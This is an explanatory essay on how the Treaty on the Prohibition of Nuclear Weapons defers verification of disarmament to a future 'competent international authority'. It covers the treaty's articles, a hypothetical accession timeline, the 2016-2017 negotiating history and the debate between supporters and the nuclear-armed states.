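# Deferred verification in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

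## What the treaty prohibits and what it leaves for later

The *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (TPNW) bars its members from developing, owning, using or hosting nuclear weapons, or threatening to use them. Older agreements cap the number of nuclear weapons or try to stop their spread; the TPNW is the only global treaty that outlaws them. A country that joins while it still has nuclear weapons must destroy them under outside supervision, but the treaty does not name the supervisor. Members are to designate a "competent international authority" later, and the text contains very little on how that authority should do its work.

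About 130 governments helped negotiate the treaty at the United Nations in New York. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*, they adopted it on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. A state takes on the treaty's obligations only by ratifying or acceding to it, and the treaty could enter into force only 90 days after the fiftieth state had done so. Honduras became the fiftieth on 24 October 2020, and the treaty took effect on 22 January 2021.

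The treaty had 75 *states parties*, the states legally bound by it, when its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026. Another 26 had signed but not yet ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they are just over half of the world's states. The conference ended on 4 December with a joint declaration rejecting nuclear deterrence, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the parties also took nine decisions, all by consensus.

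None of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) has joined the treaty. They stayed away from the conference, as Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) noted, and so did the countries that rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, including the NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor*, which tracks every state's compliance with the treaty, the nine states had 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026. The treaty therefore currently binds only states that have no nuclear weapons, and its procedures for disarming a state have never been used.

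### Verification and safeguards

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a state is keeping its obligations and judging whether that evidence is good enough. The evidence may come from on-site inspectors, seals and cameras, radiation measurements, data exchanges or satellite pictures.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, runs the best-developed system of this kind in the nuclear field. Its *safeguards* work much like a financial audit. A state declares its nuclear material, chiefly uranium and plutonium, and keeps accounts of it. IAEA inspectors then compare the accounts with what they find in reactors, fuel plants and laboratories, to detect any diversion of material from peaceful use into weapons. Under a *comprehensive safeguards agreement*, the standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, safeguards cover all of a state's nuclear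 material. The model text for these agreements is INFCIRC/153.

An audit of declared material can miss material that a state does not declare. The *Additional Protocol*, a further agreement that is voluntary for most states, gives the IAEA more information and wider access so that it can also look for undeclared activity. Norwegian People's Aid found that, at the end of 2025, 138 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, 46 had only the comprehensive agreement and four had neither. Of the treaty's 74 parties at that date, 53 had both and 21 had only the comprehensive agreement.

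The IAEA designed these safeguards for states without nuclear weapons. Its inspectors account for material in civilian plants and do not routinely count warheads or observe their dismantlement. Safeguards cover even less in the nuclear-armed states. The five that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards only on certain material and facilities. India, Israel and Pakistan accept them on specified items, and the IAEA has done no verification inside North Korea since 2009. The TPNW gives the competent international authority the task of verifying that one of these states has eliminated its whole weapons programme, which is different from auditing a power reactor.

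### The obligations in Articles 1 to 4

Under Article 1, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, to transfer or receive them, or to use them or threaten to use them. It may not help or encourage anyone else to do these things, seek help in doing them itself, or allow another country's nuclear weapons on territory it controls. This last ban goes further than the NPT, which does not formally forbid such hosting as long as the owner keeps control of the weapons. Norwegian People's Aid reads the hosting clause strictly. In its view, a stay of about 72 hours would probably breach the clause in normal circumstances, and a shorter one would at a moment of high tension. Article 16 excludes reservations, so a state cannot join the treaty and exempt itself from parts of it.

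Article 2 requires each state to submit a declaration to the UN Secretary-General within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force for that state. The state declares whether it used to have nuclear weapons and has eliminated its programme, whether it has any now, and whether another state's are on its territory. The Secretary-General passes the declarations to the other parties. Indonesia, Sierra Leone and Solomon Islands all ratified on 24 September 2024. The treaty entered into force for them 90 days later, on 23 December, so their declarations were due on 22 January 2025. All three met the deadline, Sierra Leone on the last day. The declaration requires only yes-or-no answers, so a nuclear-armed state would have to admit that it had weapons but would not have to give their number or location, or the amount of plutonium and enriched uranium it held for weapons.

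Article 3 requires states without nuclear weapons to keep whatever IAEA safeguards obligations they had when the treaty entered into force in January 2021. Any of these states that lacks a comprehensive safeguards agreement must start negotiating one within 180 days and bring it into force within 18 months. Norwegian People's Aid interprets Article 3 to mean that a state that had an Additional Protocol in January 2021 must keep it, but that other states need not conclude one. Some supporters of disarmament think this minimum is too low. The 18-month rule has so far applied to three parties, Guinea-Bissau, Palestine and Timor-Leste, and all three have brought an agreement into force.

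Article 4 gives nuclear-armed states two ways to join the treaty. Under one, *destroy and join*, a state first eliminates its weapons and dismantles or irreversibly converts the programme's factories and other facilities. It then joins the treaty, and verification follows. The state must cooperate with the competent international authority, which checks that the programme is gone and reports to the states parties. It must also open talks with the IAEA within 180 days and have a safeguards agreement in force within 18 months. These requirements apply only to states that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017, the day the treaty was adopted. South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal decades earlier and is now a party, must declare its former programme under Article 2 but does not have to undergo verification under Article 4.

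Under *join and destroy*, a state joins while still armed. This would immediately put it in breach of Article 1, so Article 4 lifts the ban on possession for as long as the state is disarming. The state must take its weapons off operational status immediately and destroy them by a fixed deadline, under a legally binding plan that covers the whole programme. It has 60 days to submit the plan. The competent international authority then negotiates the plan with the state and sends it to the next meeting of states parties or review conference for approval. The state reports on its progress at every meeting until it has finished. It does not have to open safeguards talks with the IAEA until it has completed the plan. Once the resulting agreement is in force, the state submits a final declaration that it has met its obligations.

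Article 4 sets a higher safeguards standard than Article 3 for both groups of states. A state's agreement with the IAEA must give "credible assurance" that declared nuclear material remains in peaceful use and that the state has no undeclared material or activities. Norwegian People's Aid takes this to require at least a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a full Additional Protocol. It also notes that the treaty specifies no safeguards for a join-and-destroy state between joining and the end of elimination. Negotiators could include some in the elimination plan.

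A host country need only have the foreign weapons removed from its territory by a deadline and then declare that this has been done. Norwegian People's Aid lists seven states to which this would apply if they joined: Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and Belarus. The competent international authority has no role in this one obligation, because its mandate in Article 4(6) covers the paragraphs on nuclear-armed states but not the paragraph on hosts. The other parties would have to rely on the host's declaration and any intelligence they gathered themselves.

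### What the text leaves open

Article 4(6) obliges the states parties to choose a "competent international authority or authorities", where "competent" means having the legal power to act. The authority will agree with each nuclear-armed state on how to eliminate its weapons programme permanently, and then verify that this has happened. It could be an existing organisation or a new one. The IAEA is an obvious candidate for some of the work, but Article 4 names it only for the safeguards agreement. According to Norwegian People's Aid, the parties were still exploring options in March 2026 for the authority's composition and its cooperation with the IAEA.

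The treaty leaves verification methods just as open. It does not specify which kinds of site the authority may inspect, when data exchanges take place, or how close an inspector may get to a warhead whose design is secret. These details would have to be set in each state's plan or in rules that the parties agree on beforehand.

The treaty also does not specify how much confidence verification must provide. It requires elimination to be "verified and irreversible" but defines neither word. An authority could take "verified" to mean that inspectors watched the destruction of every declared warhead, or that they also searched for undeclared warheads and were satisfied that none existed. Such a search would require far more access and still leave some doubt. A state negotiating its own plan would therefore have good reason to prefer the less demanding interpretation, while its rivals would have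 reason to insist on the search.

In Article 4, the negotiators also postponed setting a deadline for destroying the weapons, but only until the first meeting of states parties, held in Vienna in June 2022. Its decisions, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a collection of treaty documents, allow at most ten years for destruction. A later meeting may grant up to five more years for "unexpected difficulties". Host countries have at most 90 days to remove foreign weapons.

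The states parties can fill the remaining gaps by designating an authority at one of their meetings. If they have not done so by the time the treaty enters into force for a state that has nuclear weapons, or had them after July 2017, Article 4(6) requires the UN Secretary-General to convene an extraordinary meeting "to take any decisions that may be required". The article sets no deadline for this meeting and does not require it to designate an authority. In the action plan they adopted in Vienna, the parties confirmed that they need not designate one even by the day a nuclear-armed state joins, and said that further reflection and technical work is the better course at this early stage.

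Article 8 also allows the parties to adopt additional protocols to the treaty on verified elimination, which are unrelated to the IAEA's Additional Protocol. They could use one to write detailed inspection rules. Article 10 allows them to amend the treaty itself, which is slower. With 75 parties, a majority (38) must agree to consider a proposal, two thirds of all parties (50) must vote for it, and a majority (38) must ratify it before it enters into force. The amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so a nuclear-armed state that had already joined could decline a stricter verification rule and remain a party on the old terms.

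Under Article 9, the costs of verification, of destroying the weapons and of closing or converting the facilities "should be borne by" the states parties to which they apply, meaning those that are disarming. This wording is a little softer than that for the costs of meetings, which "shall" be borne by all participants, including observers.

Article 17 also allows a state to withdraw if the state itself decides that extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give notice and include a statement of the events. The withdrawal takes effect 12 months later, but a state that is then a party to an armed conflict stays bound until it is no longer a party to it. A join-and-destroy state could therefore give notice halfway through its plan, with half its warheads left, and lawfully leave the treaty a year later.

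### A worked example

Suppose a nuclear-armed state chooses to join the treaty and then destroy its weapons, and the treaty binds it from 1 January 2030. The table shows how Article 4 would apply to the state, with the ten years for destruction counted from the day of joining.

| Date | What has to happen | Is the authority needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2029 | The state deposits its ratification, which starts a 90-day wait | No |
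| 1 January 2030 | The treaty binds the state, which takes its weapons off operational status immediately | The text gives no one the task of checking this step |
| 31 January 2030 | Last day for the Article 2 declaration | No |
| 2 March 2030 | Last day for submitting the plan | No, the plan can go to the states parties instead |
| Between 2030 and about 2032 | The authority negotiates the plan with the state and submits it to the next meeting for approval | Yes |
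| From approval to 1 January 2040 | The state destroys its weapons and reports to every meeting | Yes, to verify the destruction |
| 1 January 2040, or 2045 with the full extension | Deadline for destruction; IAEA talks must open by the day the plan is complete | Yes, to confirm the elimination, but not for the IAEA talks |
| 1 July 2041, or 2046 | Last day for the safeguards agreement to enter into force if the talks opened on the deadline; the final declaration follows | No |

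For the first two months, the state can meet every deadline even if no authority exists. By 3 March 2030 it has submitted its plan, which Article 4 requires the authority to negotiate. If there is no authority, the process cannot proceed until the extraordinary meeting makes a decision. By then the nuclear-armed state is a state party, with a seat at the meeting that chooses its verifier. The other parties could avoid this by acting in the 90 days after 3 October 2029. Article 8 lets any party request an extraordinary meeting if a third of the parties support it, which means 25 states at the present membership. However, 90 days is a short time to set up an inspectorate, especially one with enough technical knowledge to judge whether the state's proposals can be checked, as the plan requires.

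Some of the later dates could slip. The Vienna decision does not specify when the ten years begin. If they ran from the approval of the plan, the deadline could move to about 2042, or 2047 with an extension. The limit also applies only to destroying weapons, while the plan covers facilities too, so a state might destroy its last warhead in 2040 and still be converting a plutonium plant some years later. The duty to open IAEA talks would then start later as well. On the dates in the table, the treaty guarantees comprehensive IAEA safeguards only eleven and a half years after the state joined. Until then, outside checking is limited to what the authority has managed to write into the plan.

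If the same state had destroyed its weapons first and joined on the same day, the IAEA would become involved much sooner. Talks would have to begin by 30 June 2030, and the agreement would have to be in force by 1 July 2031. But the authority would have work to do from the first day, with no plan to guide it and no warheads left to inspect, and Article 4 sets no deadline for it to reach a conclusion.

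## The case for banning first, and how the negotiators came to it

Disarmament campaigners originally wanted to settle verification at the start. In 1997 three international associations of lawyers, scientists and physicians published a model nuclear weapons convention, a complete draft treaty, and Costa Rica circulated it at the United Nations. The associations revised the text in 2007, and Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted the new version. The drafters based their text on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 because it combines a ban with declarations, deadlines and a permanent inspectorate.

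A nuclear-armed state joining the model convention would have declared all its weapons, nuclear material, facilities and delivery vehicles, and their locations. It would then have disarmed in five phases: taking its weapons off alert, withdrawing them from deployment, separating the warheads from their missiles and aircraft, disabling the warheads and disfiguring their "pits" (the cores of plutonium or enriched uranium), and placing the material under international control. A new agency would have checked each phase through routine inspections, short-notice challenge inspections, sensors and satellite images. Citizens who reported violations would have had legal protection.

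Governments never opened negotiations on such a detailed treaty. Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova explained why in a paper for UNIDIR's *Negotiation of a Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* (2017), a guide that the UN's disarmament research institute prepared for the negotiators. The nuclear-armed states needed to take part, and most of them either opposed the idea or thought it premature. Also, nobody yet had a full set of methods for verifying that a warhead had been dismantled. From about 2010, as governments paid more attention to the human consequences of a nuclear explosion and disarmament talks remained stalled, the debate moved to a shorter treaty that states without nuclear weapons could negotiate among themselves.

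### The options in 2016

In 2016 the UN General Assembly convened a working group in Geneva, open to every member state, to discuss what legal measures a world without nuclear weapons would need. The group met 30 times between February and August. Arms Control Today's *Group Seeks Nuclear Ban Negotiations* reported that none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, although countries under American nuclear protection did. The group's report, *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (United Nations, 2016), describes several possible treaties, which differed a good deal in when states would settle verification.

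| Proposal | What states would agree first | When they would settle verification |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive convention | Prohibitions and a phased programme of elimination with a deadline | In the same treaty |
| Short ban | General prohibitions and a political commitment to a world without nuclear weapons | In later negotiations |
| Framework agreement | A set of linked treaties, or one umbrella treaty with protocols, perhaps starting with a ban on use | Step by step, in further agreements |
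| Hybrid | A ban, negotiated immediately | In protocols attached to the ban |
| Progressive approach | Smaller steps, such as bringing the nuclear test ban into force and ending production of material for weapons | When arsenals had become very small, before a final treaty |

A majority of the participating states favoured the short ban. The report describes such a treaty as "an interim or partial step" that would leave the verified destruction of weapons to future negotiations. Many of the states that wanted a comprehensive convention also supported the ban. They did not have to give up the larger treaty, and the ban's supporters could start on it without anyone else's agreement.

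Twenty-four states, including close allies of the United States, preferred the progressive approach and opposed the recommendation to negotiate a ban in 2017. The group adopted its report on 19 August by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions. In December the General Assembly called a conference to negotiate a treaty that would prohibit nuclear weapons and lead towards their elimination. In the same resolution, it noted that states would need further measures for "irreversible, verifiable and transparent destruction". The delegates who met in New York three months later therefore had no instruction to design an inspection system.

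### How Article 4 took shape

The conference met from 27 to 31 March 2017 and again from 15 June to 7 July, under Elayne Whyte Gómez, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN in Geneva. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, and so did most of their allies.

Whyte Gómez circulated the first text, the United Nations' *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), on 22 May. Article 4 covered only states that had already destroyed their weapons. The IAEA would check that such a state had declared all its nuclear material and installations. Inspectors would have full access to any place associated with the former weapons programme and could ask to visit others case by case. For states that still had weapons, Article 5 provided only that later meetings might consider additional protocols.

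*Ban Talks Advance With Treaty Draft* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) reports that delegates called this model "South Africa-plus". South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991, and the IAEA checked the programme afterwards. Mukhatzhanova thought this model was safer to write into a treaty because negotiators could rely on the IAEA's existing tools. But she found a flaw in the draft's access rule. Its wording came from an IAEA report on South Africa, where it described visits to be made after the agency had finished its main investigation. Inspectors looking for hidden material also need the right, from the beginning, to visit places that the state has not linked to its weapons programme.

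Several delegations, including Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, wanted the treaty open to states that still had nuclear weapons. *Pathways to elimination* (Acheson, 2017), from a daily bulletin on the talks, describes how South Africa proposed to do this on 19 June. Any state could join after declaring whether it had nuclear weapons. If it did, it would give them up within time limits, which the proposal marked "X" for the conference to set. The IAEA would then verify a final declaration that the weapons were gone and that all nuclear material was under safeguards.

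Ireland argued that negotiating full arrangements for elimination was outside the conference's mandate, impossible in the time available and unnecessary. "We cannot see into the future, we can only allow for it," its delegation said. Ireland suggested that a nuclear-armed state could announce that it wished to join, and a meeting of the parties could then decide how to negotiate the terms. Malaysia also wanted a treaty to which the parties could add protocols when they needed them.

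The second text, the United Nations' *Draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), followed on 27 June. It let an armed state join if the state took its weapons off operational status, destroyed them "as soon as possible" and submitted a plan within 60 days of its declaration. It was also the first text to use the phrase "competent international authority", which it said the parties "may designate". New Zealand objected that states could now join while breaching the ban on possession. Acheson (2017), in *Dealing with disarmament in the prohibition treaty*, added that a government could interpret "as soon as possible" as letting it take as long as it liked. A state that disarmed before joining had only to help the IAEA account for its nuclear material, and no one was assigned to check the rest of its programme.

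Delegations spent the next two days in closed consultations, with an Irish representative leading the work on Articles 2 to 5. The 30 June text contained the final treaty's two routes, "destroy and join" and "join and destroy", and required the parties to designate an authority for both. Acheson (2017), in *One more week to the nuclear ban*, reports that the drafters thought nuclear-armed states should not be free to set the terms of their own disarmament and present the other parties with the result. Acheson would still have preferred a shorter text that left the whole subject to later meetings, because the negotiators had had so little time to test the wording.

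The conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one on 7 July, ten days after the authority first appeared in a draft. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, voted against it. According to a United Nations press release, the Dutch had told the conference that they doubted the treaty's effectiveness and were concerned about its relationship with existing agreements. The speed of those last days explains some of the gaps in Article 4. With another year, the conference might have defined "verified" or listed the authority's rights of access, while still leaving each state's timetable until later.

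### Why supporters would not wait for verification

The supporters' most practical argument was that they could not design inspections of arsenals whose owners had stayed out of the talks. The arsenals vary enormously in size. Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017) pointed out during the talks, in *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, that the United States and Russia had about 7,000 weapons each, while North Korea had material for perhaps ten. They counted nearly 100 suspected warhead storage sites worldwide, including 40 in Russia and four in Britain. An inspection plan has to fit a country's sites, warheads and records, and much of this information is secret. Mukhatzhanova noted that the governments themselves may be unsure how much plutonium and enriched uranium they have made for weapons.

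The model convention is some evidence against this argument, since it set out a detailed verification system without any nuclear-armed state's participation. But there was no way to find out whether those states would accept it. Mukhatzhanova warned that if the new treaty was too prescriptive about verification, states that had had no say in the text might never join. That is a good reason to leave out a dismantlement procedure for each type of warhead, but a weaker reason to leave out general rules, such as a right to inspect undeclared sites, which negotiators can write without knowing how any state's warheads work.

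Supporters also objected to giving the nuclear-armed states a veto. If a ban had to wait until those states agreed on verification, they could prevent it by refusing to take part. The working group had recent experience of this kind of deadlock. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing forum for such negotiations, had been unable to negotiate on an agreed programme of work for two decades. Under the entry-into-force rule of the 1996 nuclear test ban, any one of a list of named countries can hold up the treaty. Tim Caughley, who wrote the other paper in the UNIDIR guide, warned that the new treaty could be held up in the same way if it required even one nuclear-armed state to ratify. The negotiators instead required a set number of ratifications. Guatemala had proposed 25 and Sweden 80, and they settled on 50.

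This worked, in the sense that nuclear-armed states could not block the prohibition and the treaty is in force. But the negotiators could not stop those states from blocking disarmament by refusing to join, since a state that has not joined has no duty to disarm under the treaty.

They hoped that stigma would eventually change that. Many states in the working group wanted to treat nuclear weapons as unacceptable in anyone's hands, rather than merely ask nuclear-armed governments to rely less on them. This followed a pledge from a December 2014 conference in Vienna on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons. States that endorsed the pledge promised to work to stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate the weapons.

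Supporters expected that once a treaty outlawed the weapons and any help with them, campaigners could ask banks why they finance companies that make the weapons, and ask allied governments why they train to use them or host them. As such help became embarrassing or unlawful, keeping an arsenal would become more expensive and do more damage to a state's reputation. In time, politicians in the nuclear-armed states would be able to argue for disarmament without looking foolish. Acheson described the aim as making existing policies harder to maintain legally, politically, economically and socially. The negotiators did not include an explicit ban on financing, though, so this part of the plan depends on each party reading the ban on assistance broadly or passing its own law.

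Inspectors have no role until a government decides to disarm. *Why efforts to secure a deal on banning all nuclear weapons* (2017), an article in The Conversation, concluded that the ban did not need to spell out verification, and that the technical work could wait for a later convention, negotiated with the nuclear-armed states once they no longer saw prestige, power or security in the weapons.

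More than nine years after the vote, no nuclear-armed state and no NATO member has joined the treaty. Supporters of the stigma argument can fairly say that attitudes to slavery or chemical weapons took more than a decade to change, but they have not said how long this change should take or what would show that it is not coming. The pressure is also likely to be uneven, because campaigners can reach a British government through voters, newspapers and shareholders but have no such means of reaching the North Korean government.

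The remaining argument is that the parties can design better verification for one state at a time. Mian and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the ban require a nuclear-armed state to join through an arrangement agreed with the other parties, with details that depended on that state's history and arsenal. But they did not think the technical work should wait until a state joined, and they cited South Africa as a warning. The IAEA reported in September 1993 that it had found no sign of remaining weapons parts or missing material, but its lead inspectors wrote that their assessment was "not free from uncertainty". The agency could not conclude that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010, nineteen years after South Africa's first declaration.

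Some of that delay had other causes. The IAEA did not have the Additional Protocol, on which such conclusions rest, until 1997. Still, South Africa had only six finished weapons, and Mian and colleagues expected that a similar investigation after the fact in a large nuclear power could take decades. They urged the nuclear-armed states to start recording the assembly, movement and dismantlement of warheads now, so that inspectors could trust the records later. Deferral makes verification harder because inspectors following a plan written in 2035 cannot go back and witness what happened to a warhead in 2025.

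### Active reassurance

Five years after the vote, Philippe and Mian, two scientists at Princeton University, gave the fullest defence of the negotiators' choice. In *The TPNW and nuclear disarmament verification* (2022), a chapter in a UNIDIR volume, they argue that the absence of a single detailed plan is "more a strength than a weakness". Verification depends on the politics of the country concerned, they say, so the parties do better to fit it to each case. They add that a state that has publicly committed itself to disarm can shape the checks around its own transition, instead of accepting conditions that others set beforehand.

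This argument draws on a wider criticism of Cold War arms control. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles, each kept thousands of weapons and continued to compete in everything the agreements left out. Each assumed that the other might cheat, so their treaties had long verification annexes, and both governments trusted their own satellites and spies more than the agreed inspections. Philippe and Mian think critics of the TPNW have carried these habits over to a treaty with a different purpose, since a state that joins it is giving up the competition altogether. They also point out that most countries, as NPT members without nuclear weapons, already accept what the IAEA finds instead of inspecting one another.

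The term "active reassurance" comes from the political scientist Bruce Larkin. Under an adversarial treaty, inspectors look for violations and the state shows them what it must. Under active reassurance, the state takes public, voluntary steps to convince others that it has changed. Its leaders would explain the decision to disarm in speeches, and parliament would vote on it and make work on nuclear weapons a crime. The armed forces would withdraw missiles and bombers and destroy them in public. Weapons laboratories would close or take up other research. Officials would publish budgets and progress reports, open sites to foreign visitors and release the programme's history.

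Philippe and Mian also want laws to protect scientists and technicians who report violations. A longtime weapons plant worker may know about a storeroom that satellites would miss. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had worked on the first atomic bomb and later campaigned against nuclear weapons, proposed in 1993 that any disarmament treaty make reporting violations a right and a civic duty.

There are precedents for most of this. France invited foreign experts to see it dismantle the plants that had made its weapons material. Ukraine blew up missile silos in front of the international press. Pavel Podvig, who edited the volume and wrote its introduction, gives most weight to Kazakhstan, which inherited Soviet nuclear facilities, decided early not to keep any related to weapons, and worked with the IAEA, Russia and the United States to remove the dangerous material. In Podvig's view, this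 record of cooperation is the most reliable evidence of Kazakhstan's intentions, although compliance with its safeguards obligations is also critically important.

One of Philippe and Mian's examples fits poorly with their argument. They cite the bombers that the United States and Russia each cut up in the open so that the other's satellites could see. The two governments did this because the START agreement of 1991 required it, and they had written the requirement because neither would take the other's word. Cutting up the bombers in view was a good way to reassure a rival, but it came from the kind of bargaining that Philippe and Mian want to leave behind.

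### If the state has not changed its mind

Active reassurance assumes that by the time a nuclear-armed state ratifies the treaty, it will have become a different sort of state, with an interest in proving it. Philippe and Mian reason that nuclear weapons are so deeply rooted in a country's armed forces, industries and national identity that no government could renounce them without a long and visible political upheaval.

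For some countries this may well be right. It is hard to imagine France joining without years of public argument, and a French government that won the argument would want the world to know. But a government can ratify the treaty without changing its view of nuclear weapons, and governments give up weapons for many reasons. They may need money or relief from sanctions, or they may have lost a war. Ukraine sent its Soviet warheads to Russia in exchange for security assurances and compensation. South Africa, the only country to have built nuclear weapons itself and then given them up, did so in secret. It joined the NPT in 1991 and did not reveal the programme until March 1993. Its disarmament was real, yet for nearly two years it did not offer the openness that Philippe and Mian expect of a state that has changed. They themselves describe the precedents as limited in scope and scale.

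A state with 200 warheads could join and secretly keep ten. It could hold a parliamentary vote, close a laboratory, invite cameras and destroy 190 warheads. To an observer, it would look the same as an honest state that had only 190. To tell the two apart, other countries need measures that only an honest state can easily accept, such as inspections of any site at short notice. Protection for whistle-blowers is another such measure, but only where courts and newspapers are free enough to make the protection real.

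Even a government acting in good faith can make an inaccurate declaration if its plutonium records are incomplete. The people who most need convincing may also be outside the treaty. If only one of India and Pakistan disarmed, the other's generals would study the inspectors' evidence more carefully than the disarming government's speeches.

Philippe and Mian's scheme keeps the competent international authority and the IAEA, so it does not rely on goodwill alone. Podvig adds that technical checks give an honest state a definite procedure for showing that it has complied. The dispute is over how much to rely on goodwill and how much on technical checks. The more cautious view seems right. Even if a visible change of heart suggests that inspections will go well, it is a poor reason to ask for fewer of them, because the parties cannot know in advance which sort of state will apply.

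A sincere government can also lose power, and its successor may want to leave the treaty. Acheson (2017) reported in *And the text goes to translation* that on 5 July 2017, two days before the vote, several delegations tried to remove the clause that allows a party to withdraw. The attempt failed. Supporters of such clauses argue that a state will join more readily if it knows it can leave. The final treaty requires twelve months' notice, up from three in the drafts of May and June.

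The usefulness of that year's notice depends on how quickly a former nuclear power could rearm. Mian and colleagues cite a 1997 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which estimated that such a country could make a dozen simple nuclear weapons in as little as a few months in an emergency, even if it had made no effort to preserve the ability. A hundred modern thermonuclear warheads might take several years. A new government that fully complied with the treaty would therefore give its neighbours somewhat more than a year's warning of a small arsenal, but one that began work in secret before giving notice might give them almost none.

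The estimate assumes that the country already has plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Without it, the government would first have to produce tens or hundreds of kilograms, which takes longer and is easier to detect. Mian and colleagues therefore wanted the negotiators to consider banning the production, stockpiling and use of such material for any purpose. Acheson asked only for an explicit duty to eliminate the material from weapons programmes. The treaty contains neither provision. A disarmed state may keep its former weapons material for peaceful use under IAEA safeguards, and a later government could withdraw from the treaty with the material still in the country. If a state joins while armed, the parties could close this gap by insisting that its plan include disposing of the material, but a state that disarms before joining has no plan for them to approve.

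## The nuclear-armed states' case against the treaty

In the autumn of 2016, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against opening negotiations on a ban. In the UK government's *Explanation of vote*, the three argued that a ban would not improve security, build trust between nuclear-armed states, or solve the "considerable technical and procedural challenges" of verifying disarmament.

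On 7 July 2017, the day the conference adopted the treaty, the United States, the United Kingdom and France announced that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it". According to TASS's *UK, US, France not to sign nuclear weapons ban treaty*, they said that joining would be incompatible with nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. They credited deterrence with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years, and did not mention verification. The US government did mention verification in a separate statement, reprinted in Pacific Sentinel's *USA* (2017). It said that disarmament would require a transformed security environment, the participation of the nuclear-armed states, "rigorous verification" and "swift and sure enforcement", and that the treaty met none of these requirements.

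In October 2018, Russia and China joined the United States, the United Kingdom and France in criticising the treaty. In the *P5 Joint Statement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published by the UK government, these five permanent members of the UN Security Council said that the ban ignored regional security problems, contradicted the NPT and did nothing to increase trust and transparency. They also denied that it could contribute to customary international law, the rules that bind states through general practice even if they have signed nothing. Russia had already complained at a meeting that April that the treaty rested on the "false premise" that states could disarm without considering strategic realities. China was the only one of the five not to criticise the treaty openly at that meeting, according to Tytti Erästö of the Stockholm International Peace Research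 Institute, who quotes Russia's complaint in her yearbook chapter, *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*.

The other four nuclear-armed states have said less. In the UN committee vote on opening the negotiations, Israel voted against, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea voted in favour. Two years later, as the United Nations' *Possessing Atomic Bomb ‘Shameful as Depending on Chemical, Biological Weapon’* records, Pakistan told the same committee that frustration over slow disarmament had led to an initiative outside the Conference on Disarmament. India wanted the Conference, where every member has a veto, to negotiate a ban on using nuclear weapons, but would meanwhile keep a "credible minimum" deterrent. North Korea's delegate talked about peace on the Korean Peninsula. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it can hardly discuss publicly how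 it would give them up.

Chatham House (2021) noted that NATO's governing council rejected the treaty on 20 September 2017, the day it opened for signature. The allies objected that the ban disregarded the security environment and could undermine the NPT and IAEA safeguards. In December 2020, NATO added that the treaty "lacks any rigorous or clear mechanisms for verification".

France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), also made on behalf of the United Kingdom and the United States, says the three governments do not see the treaty as an effective disarmament measure and prefer an "incremental, verifiable approach". NATO's *North Atlantic Council statement on the occasion of the 11th review conference* (2026) rejects any attempt to delegitimise deterrence and repeats that the treaty does not change the allies' legal obligations.

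Governments often run several arguments together in these statements. Better verification would answer some of them and leave others untouched.

### Agreeing to disarm before knowing the checks

Christopher Ford, an American official who worked on the issue at the White House and then the State Department, made the fullest case about verification. In *Responding to the “Ban”*, Ford (2017) complained that the treaty left every significant question about verifying disarmament until later, without specifying what those questions were or when the parties would settle them. In a speech in Reykjavik, Ford (2018) called the treaty a "well-intentioned mistake". A government thinking of joining would want to know in advance whether the inspections would work and how to admit inspectors without revealing how to build a bomb. Ford concluded that no nuclear-armed state would willingly disarm on such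 terms.

Hidden warheads matter more as arsenals shrink. Ten make little difference between rivals with 5,000 each, but if both have promised to go to zero and only one hides ten, that state has a nuclear monopoly. A state willing to make modest cuts with imperfect inspections may therefore want much stricter ones before it gives up its last weapons. This objection would disappear if inspections were perfect and a government knew their terms before it joined.

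Supporters reply that the treaty does not require any state to disarm alone or without verification. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to eliminate nuclear weapons* calls the charges of "unilateral" and "unverifiable" disarmament misleading. A state may disarm by itself, as many of the treaty's critics insist North Korea must, but the Monitor points out that nuclear-armed states could also join through an arrangement for mutual elimination. The United States and Russia, for instance, could spend years negotiating inspections and then ratify the treaty on the same day.

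This is a good answer to the charge that the treaty is "unilateral", but only half an answer to the charge that it is "unverifiable". The Monitor notes that the TPNW is the only binding multilateral treaty that requires verification of nuclear disarmament, and that the NPT has no such requirement. However, Ford's complaint was that the treaty provides no method, and the Monitor itself predicts that the parties will need many years to agree on one. NATO's 2020 description of the treaty remains accurate.

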